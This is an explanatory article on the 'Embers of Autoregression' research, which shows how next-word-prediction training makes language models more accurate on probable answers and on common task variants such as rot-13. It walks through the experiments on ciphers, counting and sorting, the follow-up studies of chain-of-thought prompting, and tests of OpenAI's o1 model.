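# "Embers of Autoregression": how training on next-word prediction shapes what language models get right and wrong

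## Why would probability matter when a question has only one right answer?

The paper "Embers of Autoregression" examines how training shapes large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and why they can fail on simple questions that have exactly one right answer. One of its examples uses a shift cipher, in which the writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet and the reader moves it back. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" starts "Jryy, vg jnf abg". GPT-4, at the time OpenAI's most capable model, decoded the whole message correctly. When it received the same sentence encoded with a shift of 12, and instructions to match, it answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

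Decoding rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, is no harder than decoding rot-12, which shifts each letter by 12. But rot-13 is over a hundred times more common in Internet text, because puzzle forums use it to hide hints and hardly anyone uses rot-12. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that this difference in frequency is what affects a language model's accuracy. R. Thomas McCoy, Shunyu Yao, Dan Friedman, Mathew Hardy and Thomas Griffiths were all at Princeton when they posted the paper in September 2023. A revised version (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) appeared in PNAS in October 2024, under a longer title that begins *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, and covers five models instead of the original two.

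The title "Embers of Autoregression" is a response to "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 2023 paper in which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft argued that GPT-4 showed early signs of general intelligence. McCoy and colleagues did not dispute those signs, but argued that embers of autoregression were also visible. An ember is a pattern in a model's behaviour that remains from its training in next-word prediction, even when people use the model for something quite different.

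### How predicting words teaches other tasks

Autoregression means predicting the next word from the text so far. More precisely, the model predicts the next token, which is often a whole word and sometimes part of one. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "I wrote a", a good model gives a high probability to "letter" or "book" and a low one to "waffle". Almost any context has several reasonable continuations, so the model is trained from the start to predict probabilities.

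A network starts training with random numbers as its parameters. The training program feeds it a passage, compares its prediction at each position with the actual next word, and adjusts the parameters to make that word more probable next time. After many passages, the predictions become good. To generate text with the trained model, a program picks a word using the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Developers usually train a chatbot further so that it follows instructions, but McCoy and colleagues set this step aside because the next-word stage is much longer.

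Models learn other abilities because the text contains examples of them. A model that predicts well after the words "In summary" must have learned something about summarising, and one that predicts well after "17 + 34 =" must have learned some arithmetic. Similarly, a model can learn a little rot-13 from a forum post that gives a hint in rot-13 next to its plain version. How much training a model gets on a task depends on how often people happened to write the task out. McCoy and colleagues call this quantity task probability, the chance that a random sample of text will illustrate the task.

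### Reasoning from the problem to the behaviour

McCoy and colleagues call their method teleological, from the Greek *telos*, meaning goal. They work out what problem a system had to solve, then use that to predict what it will do well and badly. Their example from biology is Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and must find them months later. It does better on spatial memory tests than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on buried food, and a biologist could have guessed this without studying either bird's brain.

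In cognitive science the idea goes back to David Marr, Roger Shepard and John Anderson. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, says the three converged on the strategy of finding the abstract problem behind some part of cognition and using its ideal solution to explain why people behave as they do. Marr's book *Vision* (1982) illustrates this by asking why a cash register adds prices instead of multiplying them. The reason is that shoppers expect a bill to follow certain rules. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for two piles separately should come to the same total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Those rules define addition, however the register is built. Marr called this kind of explanation the computational level of analysis and placed two levels beneath it, the algorithm and the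 hardware. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had already described the top level as the most neglected and the most important.

Shepard used the same strategy to look for universal laws of cognition. Anderson made it into a procedure, rational analysis, in which the predictions, as Anderson (1991), in *Is human cognition adaptive?*, put it, come from the statistical structure of the environment and not from assumptions about the structure of the mind. The procedure needs three ingredients, which Anderson, in *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990), lists as the system's goals, its environment and its computational constraints. Each has a counterpart in an LLM, and each can produce a mismatch when circumstances change:

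| Anderson's factor | Counterpart in an LLM | A human mismatch of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Training task: next-word prediction | Lower back pain, from walking upright on a body plan that evolved for four legs |
| Environment | Training text: text from the Internet | A taste for fatty food that formed when such food was scarce |
| Computational limits | Architecture: a neural network of the type called a Transformer | The blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the retina |

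GPT-4's failure on rot-12 is much less baffling if one thinks of the model as a next-word predictor applied to a cipher, rather than as a machine for decoding ciphers. Human back pain is similarly easier to understand once one knows that the spine evolved in animals that walked on four legs.

This kind of reasoning is easier to apply to LLMs than to organisms, because engineers write down the training objective, while biologists have to infer what evolution selected for. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that McCoy and Griffiths also worked on, gives this as the main reason for starting at Marr's top level, since the objective is one of the few things about these systems that people understand well.

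The method also has a known weakness, and McCoy and colleagues cite the classic statement of it, Gould and Lewontin's *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). That paper attacks the habit of explaining every trait of an organism as an adaptation. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces that appear whenever a builder sets a dome on rounded arches. In St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the spaces were made for the pictures, but the geometry made them unavoidable. A trait can likewise be a by-product that later became useful.

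Their other complaint was about testing. The biologist David Barash placed a stuffed male bluebird near two nests and found that the resident males attacked it, and their own mates, less after the eggs had been laid. He explained this as a defence against cuckoldry, which matters less once there are eggs. But he had shown the same dummy to the same birds three times, and they may have learned that it was a fake. Gould and Lewontin asked why he had not tested a male that first saw the dummy after laying, which would have distinguished the two explanations.

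Confusion over origins is less of a danger with LLMs because their training objective is known. The complaint about testing still applies in full, since one could blame almost any odd behaviour on next-word prediction after the fact. The 2023 version lists eleven embers, including social biases and sensitivity to how software splits text into tokens, and it is hard to say what such a broad list would exclude. The predictions about probability are easier to test because they specify in advance which of two conditions should produce more errors. McCoy and colleagues warn that a teleological analysis can be incomplete or wrong about the goal, and that its predictions count for nothing until someone tests them.

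### What other kinds of test would miss

Much of the testing of LLMs uses tests designed for people. OpenAI gave GPT-4 the SAT and other real exams, and psychologists have given LLMs tests of analogical reasoning. Such tests are good at finding abilities that models share with humans but poor at finding weaknesses that humans don't have, because nobody designed them to look for those. An examiner who sees a person decode a rot-13 message will assume that the person knows the rule and could also decode rot-12, and so has no reason to test it. A subtler bias is that many questions have only one right answer, so a model that answers correctly will look human however it produced the answer.

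A more common approach, which McCoy and colleagues call desideratum-focused evaluation, starts from what the tester wants a model to do. In their rot-13 example, the obvious benchmark takes many sentences from ordinary text, encodes them and counts how many the model decodes. Improbable sentences are by definition rare in ordinary text, so a model that fails on them could still get a high score. A careful tester might add special cases, as programmers do when they check software, such as punctuation or letters that wrap around the end of the alphabet. But the tester would probably never think to check whether the model is worse at decoding implausible messages, since plausibility plays no part in how people think about ciphers.

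Someone who starts from how a model was trained would think to test whether probability matters even when a question has only one right answer. McCoy and colleagues compare this approach to studying the factory where a box was made, whereas other methods study the box itself. They would keep the other kinds of test, which show whether a model does its job, but they want an analysis of the training to suggest what those tests should include.

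### From Bayes' rule to three predictions

Suppose the input is a coded message with a request to decode it, and the output is the decoded sentence. The model's problem is to find the output that is most probable given the input, written P(output | input). Bayes' rule, a basic identity of probability theory, breaks this quantity into parts:

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

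P(input) is the same for every candidate answer, so it cannot affect their ranking. The best answer is the one with the largest P(input | output) × P(output). P(output) is the prior, the probability of the answer as a piece of text without considering the question. P(input | output) is the likelihood, the probability of this input if that answer were correct.

Decoding rot-13 is deterministic, meaning that each input has only one correct answer. Only one sentence could have produced the coded message, so the true likelihood is zero for every other sentence, and zero times any prior is still zero. If the likelihood is perfect, the prior is irrelevant and the right answer has the highest probability, however strange it is.

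Neural networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero. A model learns the cipher only approximately, so wrong answers keep some small likelihood, and one with a high enough prior probability can end up more probable than the right answer. One of the paper's test messages decodes to a sentence in which people's names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that before the model takes the code into account, "changed" has a prior weight of 100 in that position and "chanted" has a weight of 1.

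| Word in the message | Quality of the likelihood | Score for "chanted" | Score for "changed" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chanted | noisy: 0.95 for the right word, 0.02 for the wrong one | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | changed (wrong) |
| chanted | sharper: 0.99 and 0.001 | 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 | 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 | chanted (right) |
| changed | noisy: 0.95 and 0.02 | 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 | 0.95 × 100 = 95 | changed (right) |

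The noisy likelihood favours the right word, "chanted", by a factor of nearly 50. But the prior favours the wrong word by 100 to 1, so the likelihood must favour "chanted" by a factor of more than 100 to outweigh it. The sharper likelihood does, with a factor of 990. The last line of the table has the same amount of noise as the first, but the noise does no harm there because the prior also favours the right word. This leads to the prediction about output probability, that even in a deterministic task LLMs should be more accurate when the correct answer is a probable piece of text.

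This slip alone proves little. In rot-13 the letters *t* and *g* stand for each other, so a model that failed to shift one letter would also turn "chanted" into "changed". Evidence that probability matters has to come from a pattern across many messages.

The argument also needs an assumption, because Bayes' rule holds for any set of probabilities and does not by itself imply which way an imperfect model will err. The errors lean towards probable text only if the model has learned what English looks like much better than it has learned how the cipher works. That seems a safe assumption given the training, since every page of English improves the prior and only the occasional forum post teaches rot-13. The argument does not require the network to multiply two numbers internally. McCoy and colleagues explicitly do not claim that LLMs compute a prior and a likelihood; they describe the problem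 at Marr's computational level and expect behaviour that fits it. Ku and colleagues add that a Bayesian model is useful even for a system that only roughly approximates it, because the places where the system departs from the model are the ones that need another kind of explanation.

Task probability should matter because the likelihood is noisier for tasks that are rare in the training text. The model has seen few examples of which inputs go with which outputs, so its likelihoods for right and wrong answers are closer together. Suppose they are 0.3 and 0.2 (illustrative again). The right answer's likelihood is then only 1.5 times as high, and any wrong answer with twice the prior probability will beat it. In the extreme case, the likelihood is the same for every candidate and the answer depends only on the prior. The model then produces a fluent, probable sentence that has nothing to do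 with the message.

GPT-4's line about the apocalypse seems close to that case, though GPT-4 apparently used some information from the input and filled in the rest with fluent English. The line has nine words, as the true message does, and its first four words have the right lengths of four, two, three and three letters. LLMs should therefore do better on common tasks than on rare ones even when the two are equally complex, as rot-13 and rot-12 are.

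Rare inputs can also make the likelihood less certain. A model has probably seen the coded form of "time" more often than the coded form of "emit", and may handle it more reliably. McCoy and colleagues expected input probability to have the weakest of the three effects, because neural networks usually handle new inputs well when they resemble training examples. It should matter mainly when the answer depends on having seen that exact input before, as with a person's birthday, which nobody can work out from the name.

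An unfamiliar task is harder than a new example of a familiar one, because the model has to generalise to a new rule. Output probability and task probability should affect the widest range of cases. Output probability matters whenever the model is unsure of the answer, because the prior then helps decide between the candidates. Neural networks almost never assign a probability of exactly one, so the model is nearly always a little unsure.

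### The form of the claim

All three predictions are comparisons. McCoy and colleagues claim that X is harder than Y for LLMs, and they explicitly do not claim that LLMs cannot do X. To show that a model cannot decode rot-12, they would have had to try every possible prompt, including the most elaborate. But they could show that rot-12 is harder than rot-13 by asking for both in the same way, so they mostly used the plainest possible prompts. They also chose tasks on which they expected the models to make mistakes, because they could not tell which of two tasks was harder if the models scored perfectly on both.

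This makes the claim robust, but perhaps a little too hard to disprove. Better models and better prompts can raise every score without contradicting it, and McCoy and colleagues count a gap in any setting as support, even if both scores reach 100% in another. The claim's importance therefore depends on how large the gaps are and how long they last as models improve. The prediction about output probability would still be wrong for a model that made many mistakes on these tasks, but made them just as often on probable answers as on improbable ones.

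## What did the experiments find?

To test these predictions, McCoy and colleagues used eleven tasks: shift ciphers, a cipher based on keyboard layout, Pig Latin, reversing word order, moving misplaced articles, forming acronyms, counting, sorting, applying a linear function, multiplying, and giving the birthdays of public figures. A few lines of code would solve most of them. The five models in the PNAS version were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini 1.0. McCoy and colleagues reported more detailed scores for the two GPT models in the 2023 preprint.

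### How the tests worked

Each prompt described the task, gave one worked example if the instructions might be ambiguous, and asked for the answer. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero. Most conditions had 100 examples, but acronyms had 1,000 and the counting task had 30 for each number. Two smaller models, OLMo and Llama 2, scored 0% on most tasks in early trials, which was too low to reveal any difference between conditions.

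For the tasks that used sentences, the researchers took 100 ordinary sentences from Global Voices, a news site. They made a less probable set by replacing some words with unlikely but grammatical ones of the same length. They then shuffled all but the first and last words of these sentences to make the least probable set. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

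The researchers estimated probabilities with GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. The average log probability, which is closer to zero for more probable text, fell from −58 to −86 to −145 across the three sets of sentences, but stayed between −303 and −307 for their rot-13 versions. The three sets also had the same average length. The decoding test therefore varied the probability of the answer while keeping the probability of the coded message nearly constant. The matching was not always this close, so the researchers also ran logistic regressions, which estimate how much each factor affects the chance of a right answer while accounting for the others. They estimated how common a task was by searching C4, a large collection of web text.

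### Improbable answers

GPT-4 did better on probable answers than on improbable ones in all five tasks of this kind:

| Task | GPT-4, most probable answers | GPT-4, least probable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Putting reversed sentences back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Decoding Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Moving misplaced articles | 83% | 2% |
| Forming acronyms | 76% | 67% |
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |

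McCoy and colleagues found a statistically significant effect for all five models on every task, with two exceptions. Gemini 1.0 decoded no cipher messages, so it could not do worse on harder examples (a floor effect). Claude 3 showed no significant effect on acronyms, which was a true null result.

The 81-point gap for misplaced articles is the hardest to interpret because the question and answer in that task contain almost the same words. An improbable answer therefore comes with an improbable question, and the regression could not separate their effects, so McCoy and colleagues ran four versions with ordinary sentences. GPT-4 scored 83% and 62% on the two versions that turned bad English into good, and 57% and 5% on the two that did the reverse. This suggests that the answer's probability matters more than the question's, although the 62% and 57% scores are close and the direction of the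 swap clearly matters too.

The researchers also tested whether errors like "changed" for "chanted" form a pattern. They changed one word in each of a set of ordinary sentences, so that the sentence was still grammatical but odd, then encoded it in rot-13 and had the models decode it. Both GPT models restored the ordinary sentence more often than they gave the correct odd one. GPT-4 turned "otters" into "others", and "beige" into "big" in the phrase "a very beige responsibility". A failure to shift one letter could explain "changed", because rot-13 encodes *t* as *g*, but it cannot explain "others", where GPT-4 wrote *h* instead of the second *t*.

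In the counting task, the answer is a number, and its probability depends on how often people write that number. Accuracy often peaked at multiples of 10. On lists of 1 to 100 words, GPT-4's accuracy had an absolute rank correlation of 0.84 with the number's frequency and 0.70 with its size. For Claude 3, the figures were 0.85 and 0.66. Frequency was the better predictor for every model except Llama 3.

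Small numbers also tend to be common, so the preprint includes a test that holds size constant. The researchers picked twelve numbers that are at least twice as common as their neighbours, such as 30, 75 and 100, and compared each with the two numbers on either side. Both GPT models did much better on the common numbers. In one example, GPT-4 received 29 letters and answered 30. A model that loses count and guesses a round number will be right whenever the list has a round length, so a strong prior for common numbers would raise its scores on them even if it counted no more carefully.

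### Improbable questions

As predicted, the probability of the input mattered much less. McCoy and colleagues tested this by asking the models to encode ordinary and odd sentences instead of decoding them. GPT-4's accuracy at writing rot-13 fell from 21% on ordinary sentences to 11% on shuffled ones, but input probability had no significant effect on reversal, Pig Latin or acronyms. GPT-3.5's accuracy on rot-13 was too close to zero to reveal an effect, but it too did worse on improbable input when the researchers counted wrong letters instead of wrong sentences.

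The counting results were inconsistent. GPT-4 was slightly better at counting common words than rare ones, but slightly worse at counting letters than emojis. GPT-3.5 was worse at counting common words than rare ones, and better at counting letters than emojis. The researchers had no explanation for this, though three of the four differences were small.

Recalling birthdays was an exception, as expected, because a person's birth date can't be worked out from their name. GPT-4 gave the right date for 99% of people whose names appeared at least 2,000 times in a sample of C4, and for 23% of those whose names appeared 5 to 19 times. The birth dates were the same in every group, so the answers were equally probable.

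GPT-4 was less accurate when it had to write improbable text than when it had to read it. Rot-13 allows a direct comparison because 13 is half of 26, so encoding and decoding are the same operation, and the only difference is whether the English text is the input or the output. GPT-4 got 51% of ordinary sentences right when it decoded them and 21% when it encoded them. Reversing the order of words is also its own inverse, and GPT-4 scored 97% when the ordinary sentence was the output and 86% when it was the input.

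### Common and rare versions of a task

Three of the 25 possible shift ciphers are much more common in C4 than the rest. People use a shift of 1 (rot-1) to show how such ciphers work, a shift of 3 because Julius Caesar used it, and a shift of 13 on forums. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages in rot-1, 76% in rot-3 and about half in rot-13, but under 3% for every other shift. It decoded only 2% in rot-2, even though it could usually shift letters by one place or by three.

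GPT-3.5 scored 21% on rot-13 and zero on the other 24 shifts. McCoy and colleagues found that Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which suggests it used a more general method, but its accuracy still peaked at a shift of 13. Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 scored close to zero on every shift.

GPT-4 was better at rot-1 and rot-3 than at rot-13, which fits the paper's account less well because rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of documents than C4 does, since rot-1 and rot-3 appear mostly in explanations of ciphers and rot-13 mostly on forums.

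On the rare shifts, GPT-4 often produced famous sayings. It decoded a rot-10 message about a professor who founded a newspaper as "To be or not to be, that is the question", followed by more of Hamlet's speech. Its rot-10 answers were on average 68 single-letter edits away from the correct text, compared with 3 for rot-13. The researchers expected such errors from a model that relies on its prior.

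Some other errors need a different explanation. GPT-4 decoded a rot-2 sentence about a "decision" as one about a "decryption", even though "decryption" is a much less probable word. The researchers think that mentioning ciphers and decoding in the instructions made related words more likely in the answer.

The other pairs of tasks gave similar results:

| Task | GPT-4, common version | GPT-4, rare version |
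|---|---|---|
| Writing a secret language | Pig Latin: 39% | "Boar Etruscan": 13% |
| Forming an acronym | From first letters: 76% | From second letters: 3% |
| Applying a linear function | (9/5)x + 32: 33% | (7/5)x + 31: 0% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse alphabetical order: 32% |

Pig Latin moves the opening consonants of a word to the end and adds *-ay*, so that "frogs" becomes "ogsfray". Boar Etruscan, a variant invented for the experiments, adds *-uv* instead. Of the two linear functions, the common one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and the rare one has no special use.

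All five models did significantly better on first-letter acronyms and on alphabetical order. On the linear functions, McCoy and colleagues found a significant difference for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 but not for Llama 3, and Gemini 1.0 did poorly on both functions. The same three models wrote Pig Latin better than Boar Etruscan, while Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 were near zero on both. When translating back into English, all five scored higher on Pig Latin, but the difference was significant only for GPT-4 and Llama 3.

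A finer comparison used real variants of Pig Latin, which differ only in what they add to words that begin with a vowel. "And" can become "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". In the Pile, another large collection of text, the researchers found 68, 46, 26 and 8 uses of these variants, respectively. GPT-4's accuracy at writing them rose with their frequency, from 23% to 42%. Frequency significantly affected writing for every model except Llama 3, but it significantly affected reading only for Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0, perhaps because removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one.

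### The preprint's other embers

The remaining two tasks, multiplication and the keyboard cipher, tested others of the preprint's eleven embers. Multiplication tested sensitivity to wording. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when they were written in digits, 39% in lowercase words, and 17% in words with alternating capitals, such as "tWo HuNdReD".

In the keyboard cipher, each letter is replaced by the one to its right on the keyboard. GPT-4 encoded no sentence correctly, even with an example worked letter by letter. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to lack of embodiment, since a person can look at a keyboard. But GPT-4 still reached only 12% accuracy when the prompt listed the replacement for every letter, so missing knowledge of the layout was only part of the problem. The correct answers are also gibberish, which the rot-13 results suggest GPT-4 would have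 had trouble writing even if it knew the layout.

The rest of the preprint's list, drawn mainly from earlier research, includes difficulty with tasks that depend on meaning, an inability to revise text already written, limited skill at combining familiar parts in new ways, and odd memorisation. For example, models trained on one set of Wikipedia articles tended to write about the Boat Race between Oxford and Cambridge, because the set contained 159 articles about it. Many of these effects come from the content of the training text or the design of the network, so they are weaker evidence about next-word prediction than the results on probability.

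### Could the tests themselves explain the gaps?

LLMs read tokens, not letters, which could make tasks that depend on letters unfair to them. To check this, McCoy and colleagues asked both GPT models to spell 1,000 words that were each a single token. GPT-4 got 99.9% right, misspelling only "backend" as "beckend", and GPT-3.5 got 99.8%. The other three models also passed a spelling test. The researchers accept that a model may still find spelling harder to use than if it received each letter separately. That could lower cipher scores in general, but it would not explain why accuracy depends on whether the decoded sentence is plausible. It also doesn't apply to reversing the order of words or counting them, which require no spelling.

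The plain prompts are a smaller problem, because the paper claims only that models do better under some conditions than others. McCoy and colleagues also tried few-shot prompts, which give the model several solved examples before the question. Task frequency and the probability of the test examples still affected the results. Prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's scores on decoding ciphers but did not remove the overall pattern.

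It is harder to establish that the paired tasks are equally difficult. Rot-13 is its own inverse, so a model that shifts the letters in the wrong direction still gets the right answer, whereas the same mistake in rot-12 gives a wrong one. This advantage is unrelated to frequency. It cannot explain GPT-4's pattern, since GPT-4 did even better on rot-1 and rot-3, which lack the advantage, but it might contribute to the peaks at 13 in GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.

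Reverse alphabetical order may be harder for anyone, because people learn the alphabet forwards. To test whether sorting backwards is harder in general, McCoy and colleagues had the models sort numbers. Descending order is mentioned in C4 about 1.5 times as often as ascending order, whereas alphabetical order is mentioned about 150 times as often as its reverse. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending and 80% on descending order, so sorting backwards is not always harder. This does not fully settle the question for words, since comparing numbers does not depend on a memorised alphabet. The variants of Pig Latin are a better comparison, because they differ by a single letter in some of the words.

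The estimates of frequency are also rough. OpenAI has not published the text it used to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the researchers used C4 and the Pile instead. They mostly counted mentions of a task, not worked examples, and a model probably learns more from examples. They checked the cipher counts by hand, partly because ROT2 is also the name of a gene. Such counts are good enough to tell that one task is far more common than another, but too rough to tell exactly how accuracy rises with frequency, especially for Pig Latin, where the totals are so small.

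### Changing the rules of familiar tasks

Wu, Qiu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion at about the same time in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They took eleven tasks, none of which McCoy and colleagues used, and changed one of the usual assumptions in each to create what they call counterfactual tasks. For example, models had to add two-digit numbers in base 9 instead of base 10, work out what a program would do if Python numbered list items from 1 instead of 0, and judge whether chess openings were legal when the knights and bishops had swapped places.

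When GPT-4 was told to think step by step, the new rules lowered its accuracy from 98% to 39% on addition, from 74% to 25% on the programs, and from 88% to 54% on chess, where guessing would give 50%. To check that the models understood the new rules, Wu and colleagues also asked simpler questions, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 answered 90% of those correctly, so misunderstanding the rules explains little of the drop in addition.

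The results also suggest that how common a task is matters more than how close it is to the familiar version. GPT-4 scored 60% in base 8 and 74% in base 16, which are common in computing, but only 39% in base 9 and 57% in base 11, which are closer to base 10. With 16 solved examples in the prompt, it reached 99.9% in base 8 and 88% in base 9.

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the paired tasks may not be equally hard. Base 11 has one more digit to learn than base 10, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. They found that most models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, and concluded that the models had some general ability alongside procedures tied to the usual rules.

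McCoy and colleagues treat Wu and colleagues' findings as a special case of their own, because task probability also applies to tasks with no default version, such as linear functions. They also provide counts of how often several of the tasks occur, which Wu and colleagues did not have. Because the two studies agree, it is less likely that the choice of tasks produced the result.

### Two warnings for users

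McCoy and colleagues warn, based on their experiments, that people should be careful about using LLMs for tasks that are rare in the training text or whose right answer may be improbable text. They tested simple tasks with little practical use and did not determine how far the effects extend to ordinary work.

The second warning is easier to overlook because the wrong answer may read better than the right one. GPT-4's ratings of how hard it found questions were also unreliable. In September 2023, McCoy and colleagues collected fifteen wrong answers from it on counting, misplaced articles and rot-10. After each one, they asked GPT-4 to rate the question's difficulty from 1 to 10, and it answered 1 every time.

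## Do the effects persist in models that reason step by step?

The original experiments mostly asked models for an answer without intermediate steps. A model can also write out steps before its final answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This might weaken the effects of probability because each step is a smaller problem than the whole, but the effects might persist because the model still produces every step and the answer by predicting the next token.

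### Step-by-step prompts on shift ciphers

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, studied this question using only shift ciphers. In most tasks the easy versions are also the common ones, so it is hard to tell whether a model does well on them because they are easy or because it has seen them often. Shift ciphers separate the two, because the size of the shift determines how much work each letter takes, while a shift's frequency on the web depends on which shifts puzzle forums and tutorials use. The answer can also be any string of letters, so the researchers could choose how probable it was.

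They collected seven-letter strings that GPT-4's tokenizer splits into two tokens and again used GPT-2 to sort them into five groups by probability. The most probable group included "mariner" and "shrines", and the least probable included "xcbrouw". They encoded the strings with all 25 shifts and gave them to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The prompt showed how to decode "fgnl" one letter at a time, turning *f* into *s*, *g* into *t*, *n* into *a* and *l* into *y*, to get "stay".

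GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts without step-by-step reasoning and averaged 32% with it. When the researchers posed the same problem in numbers, asking GPT-4 to shift each number in a sequence instead of each letter in a word, its score was nearly perfect. GPT-4 could therefore do the arithmetic that the cipher requires, but it wasn't simply applying the rule, because then it would have done equally well with letters and numbers. Memorised answers can't explain the rise to 32% either, since most of the shifts are rare.

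The probability of the answer still made a large difference. On rot-13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most probable strings and 26% of the least probable. Prabhakar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to GPT-4's results to separate the effects of the answer's probability, the shift's frequency in web text and the number of steps per letter. All three effects were highly significant.

One can undo a shift of *n* by moving each letter back *n* places or forward 26 − *n* places, so the shortest route has min(*n*, 26 − *n*) steps. A shift of 25 takes only one step forward, while a shift of 12 takes twelve steps back. If every step carries a small risk of error, a mistake becomes more likely as the number of steps grows. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time. A seven-letter word would then be correct 93% of the time with a shift of 1, but only 43% of the time with a shift of 12, which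 takes 84 steps in all. GPT-4's accuracy did fall as the shift grew from 1 to 12, and it recovered at the largest shifts. The researchers call this noisy reasoning. They inferred the small steps from the pattern of scores, since GPT-4 wrote only one line per letter.

Rot-13 should be the hardest cipher by this count, because it takes 13 steps in either direction, but accuracy spiked at that shift. Prabhakar and colleagues take the spike as strong evidence of memorisation, because 13 is the most common shift on the web.

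Another of their findings slightly weakens that evidence. On shifts of 20 to 23, GPT-4 often moved letters by the right distance in the wrong direction. That mistake doesn't affect the answer in rot-13, where shifting either way gives the same letter, so some of the spike may not come from memory. The regression did not include a term for this. The other common shifts, 1 and 3, are also easy, so they can't show whether memory explains the spike.

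### When the answer departs from the working

A chain of thought also shows where an error arises. If GPT-4 writes the letters *S*, *T*, *A* and *Z*, its answer should be "STAZ", but it may write "STAY" because that is a much more probable word. The change is an error if the message really said "STAZ", and a lucky repair if it said "STAY" and GPT-4 had decoded the last letter wrongly. Prabhakar and colleagues counted how often each combination occurred in 100 words of each kind:

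| Cipher and type of answer | Letters right, answer right | Letters right, answer wrong | Letters wrong, answer right | Letters wrong, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-4, probable | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Rot-4, improbable | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Rot-13, probable | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Rot-13, improbable | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

On rot-13, GPT-4 wrote every letter correctly for 16 probable words and 16 improbable ones, but its final answers were right for 70 probable words and 26 improbable ones. The whole 44-point gap therefore arose when GPT-4 combined the letters into a word. Rot-4 is similar. GPT-4 wrote every letter correctly for 26 probable words and 21 improbable ones, but its final answers were right for 53 and 8. This fits the Bayesian account well. The written letters are evidence about the answer but do not determine it, and the prior still makes ordinary words more likely as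 answers.

The pull toward probable words helped in some cases and caused errors in others. GPT-4 worked out every letter correctly for 21 improbable rot-4 words, but gave the wrong final answer for 14 of them. Across all the shifts, final answers were generally less accurate than the letters worked out before them, especially when the correct answer was improbable.

GPT-4 recovered from mistakes in its written steps more often on rot-13 than on rot-4. The researchers suggest that on rot-13 it could draw on both the letters it had just written and a memorised link from the coded word to the plain one, so either could make up for a mistake in the other.

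They also tested whether writing the letters mattered, or whether the format just gave GPT-4 more computation before it answered. They told GPT-4 to go through the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. In another version, they told it to think of the correct letter without writing it down. Both times, its accuracy fell to about the level of the prompts with no steps. Filling the worked example with mistakes made little difference. GPT-4 needed to write out the decoded letters itself, but it seems to have used the example mainly as a guide to the format.

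### A model trained to reason

The prompts in that study asked ordinary language models to reason step by step. A reasoning model has had further training, usually by reinforcement learning, in working through a chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI had optimised o1, an early reasoning model, for something other than next-word prediction, so the original team tested its September 2024 preview on part of their test set. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) reported that o1 did much better than the earlier models on many of the tasks, but that its accuracy still depended on probability.

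On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy rose from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also did better on probable answers when decoding Pig Latin, moving misplaced articles and reversing lists of words.

The results on common and rare tasks were less clear. The earlier models had done much better on the common version of at least some tasks, but o1 scored about the same on both versions of all five: ciphers, Pig Latin, acronyms, linear functions and sorting. This could mean that how common a task is didn't affect o1's performance, or that the tests were too easy to reveal a difference (a ceiling effect).

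McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tests harder. For sorting, they used lists in which every word began with *i*, so that o1 had to compare at least the second letters. It then did substantially better at sorting into alphabetical order than into reverse order. For ciphers, they compared rot-13 and rot-12 on messages of different probability. o1 scored about the same on both when the answers were highly probable, but better on rot-13 when they were less probable.

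The doubts about whether the tasks in the original pairs were equally difficult also apply to these comparisons. Even so, the comparisons show that o1's equal scores on the easier tests didn't prove it was equally good at both tasks in a pair.

McCoy and colleagues proposed two causes. The first is that any system that generates text by statistical prediction may lean towards probable text, as GPT-4 did when it assembled its decoded letters. The second is that o1 may in effect weigh several chains of thought and favour one that leads to a plausible answer over one that leads to a strange but correct answer. The researchers could not test either idea because OpenAI did not let users see o1's chain of thought. Yao, who had joined OpenAI by then, took no part in this speculation. The paper suggests that a component that makes no probabilistic judgements, such as one that runs Python code, might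 remove the problem.

### Token counts as a measure of difficulty

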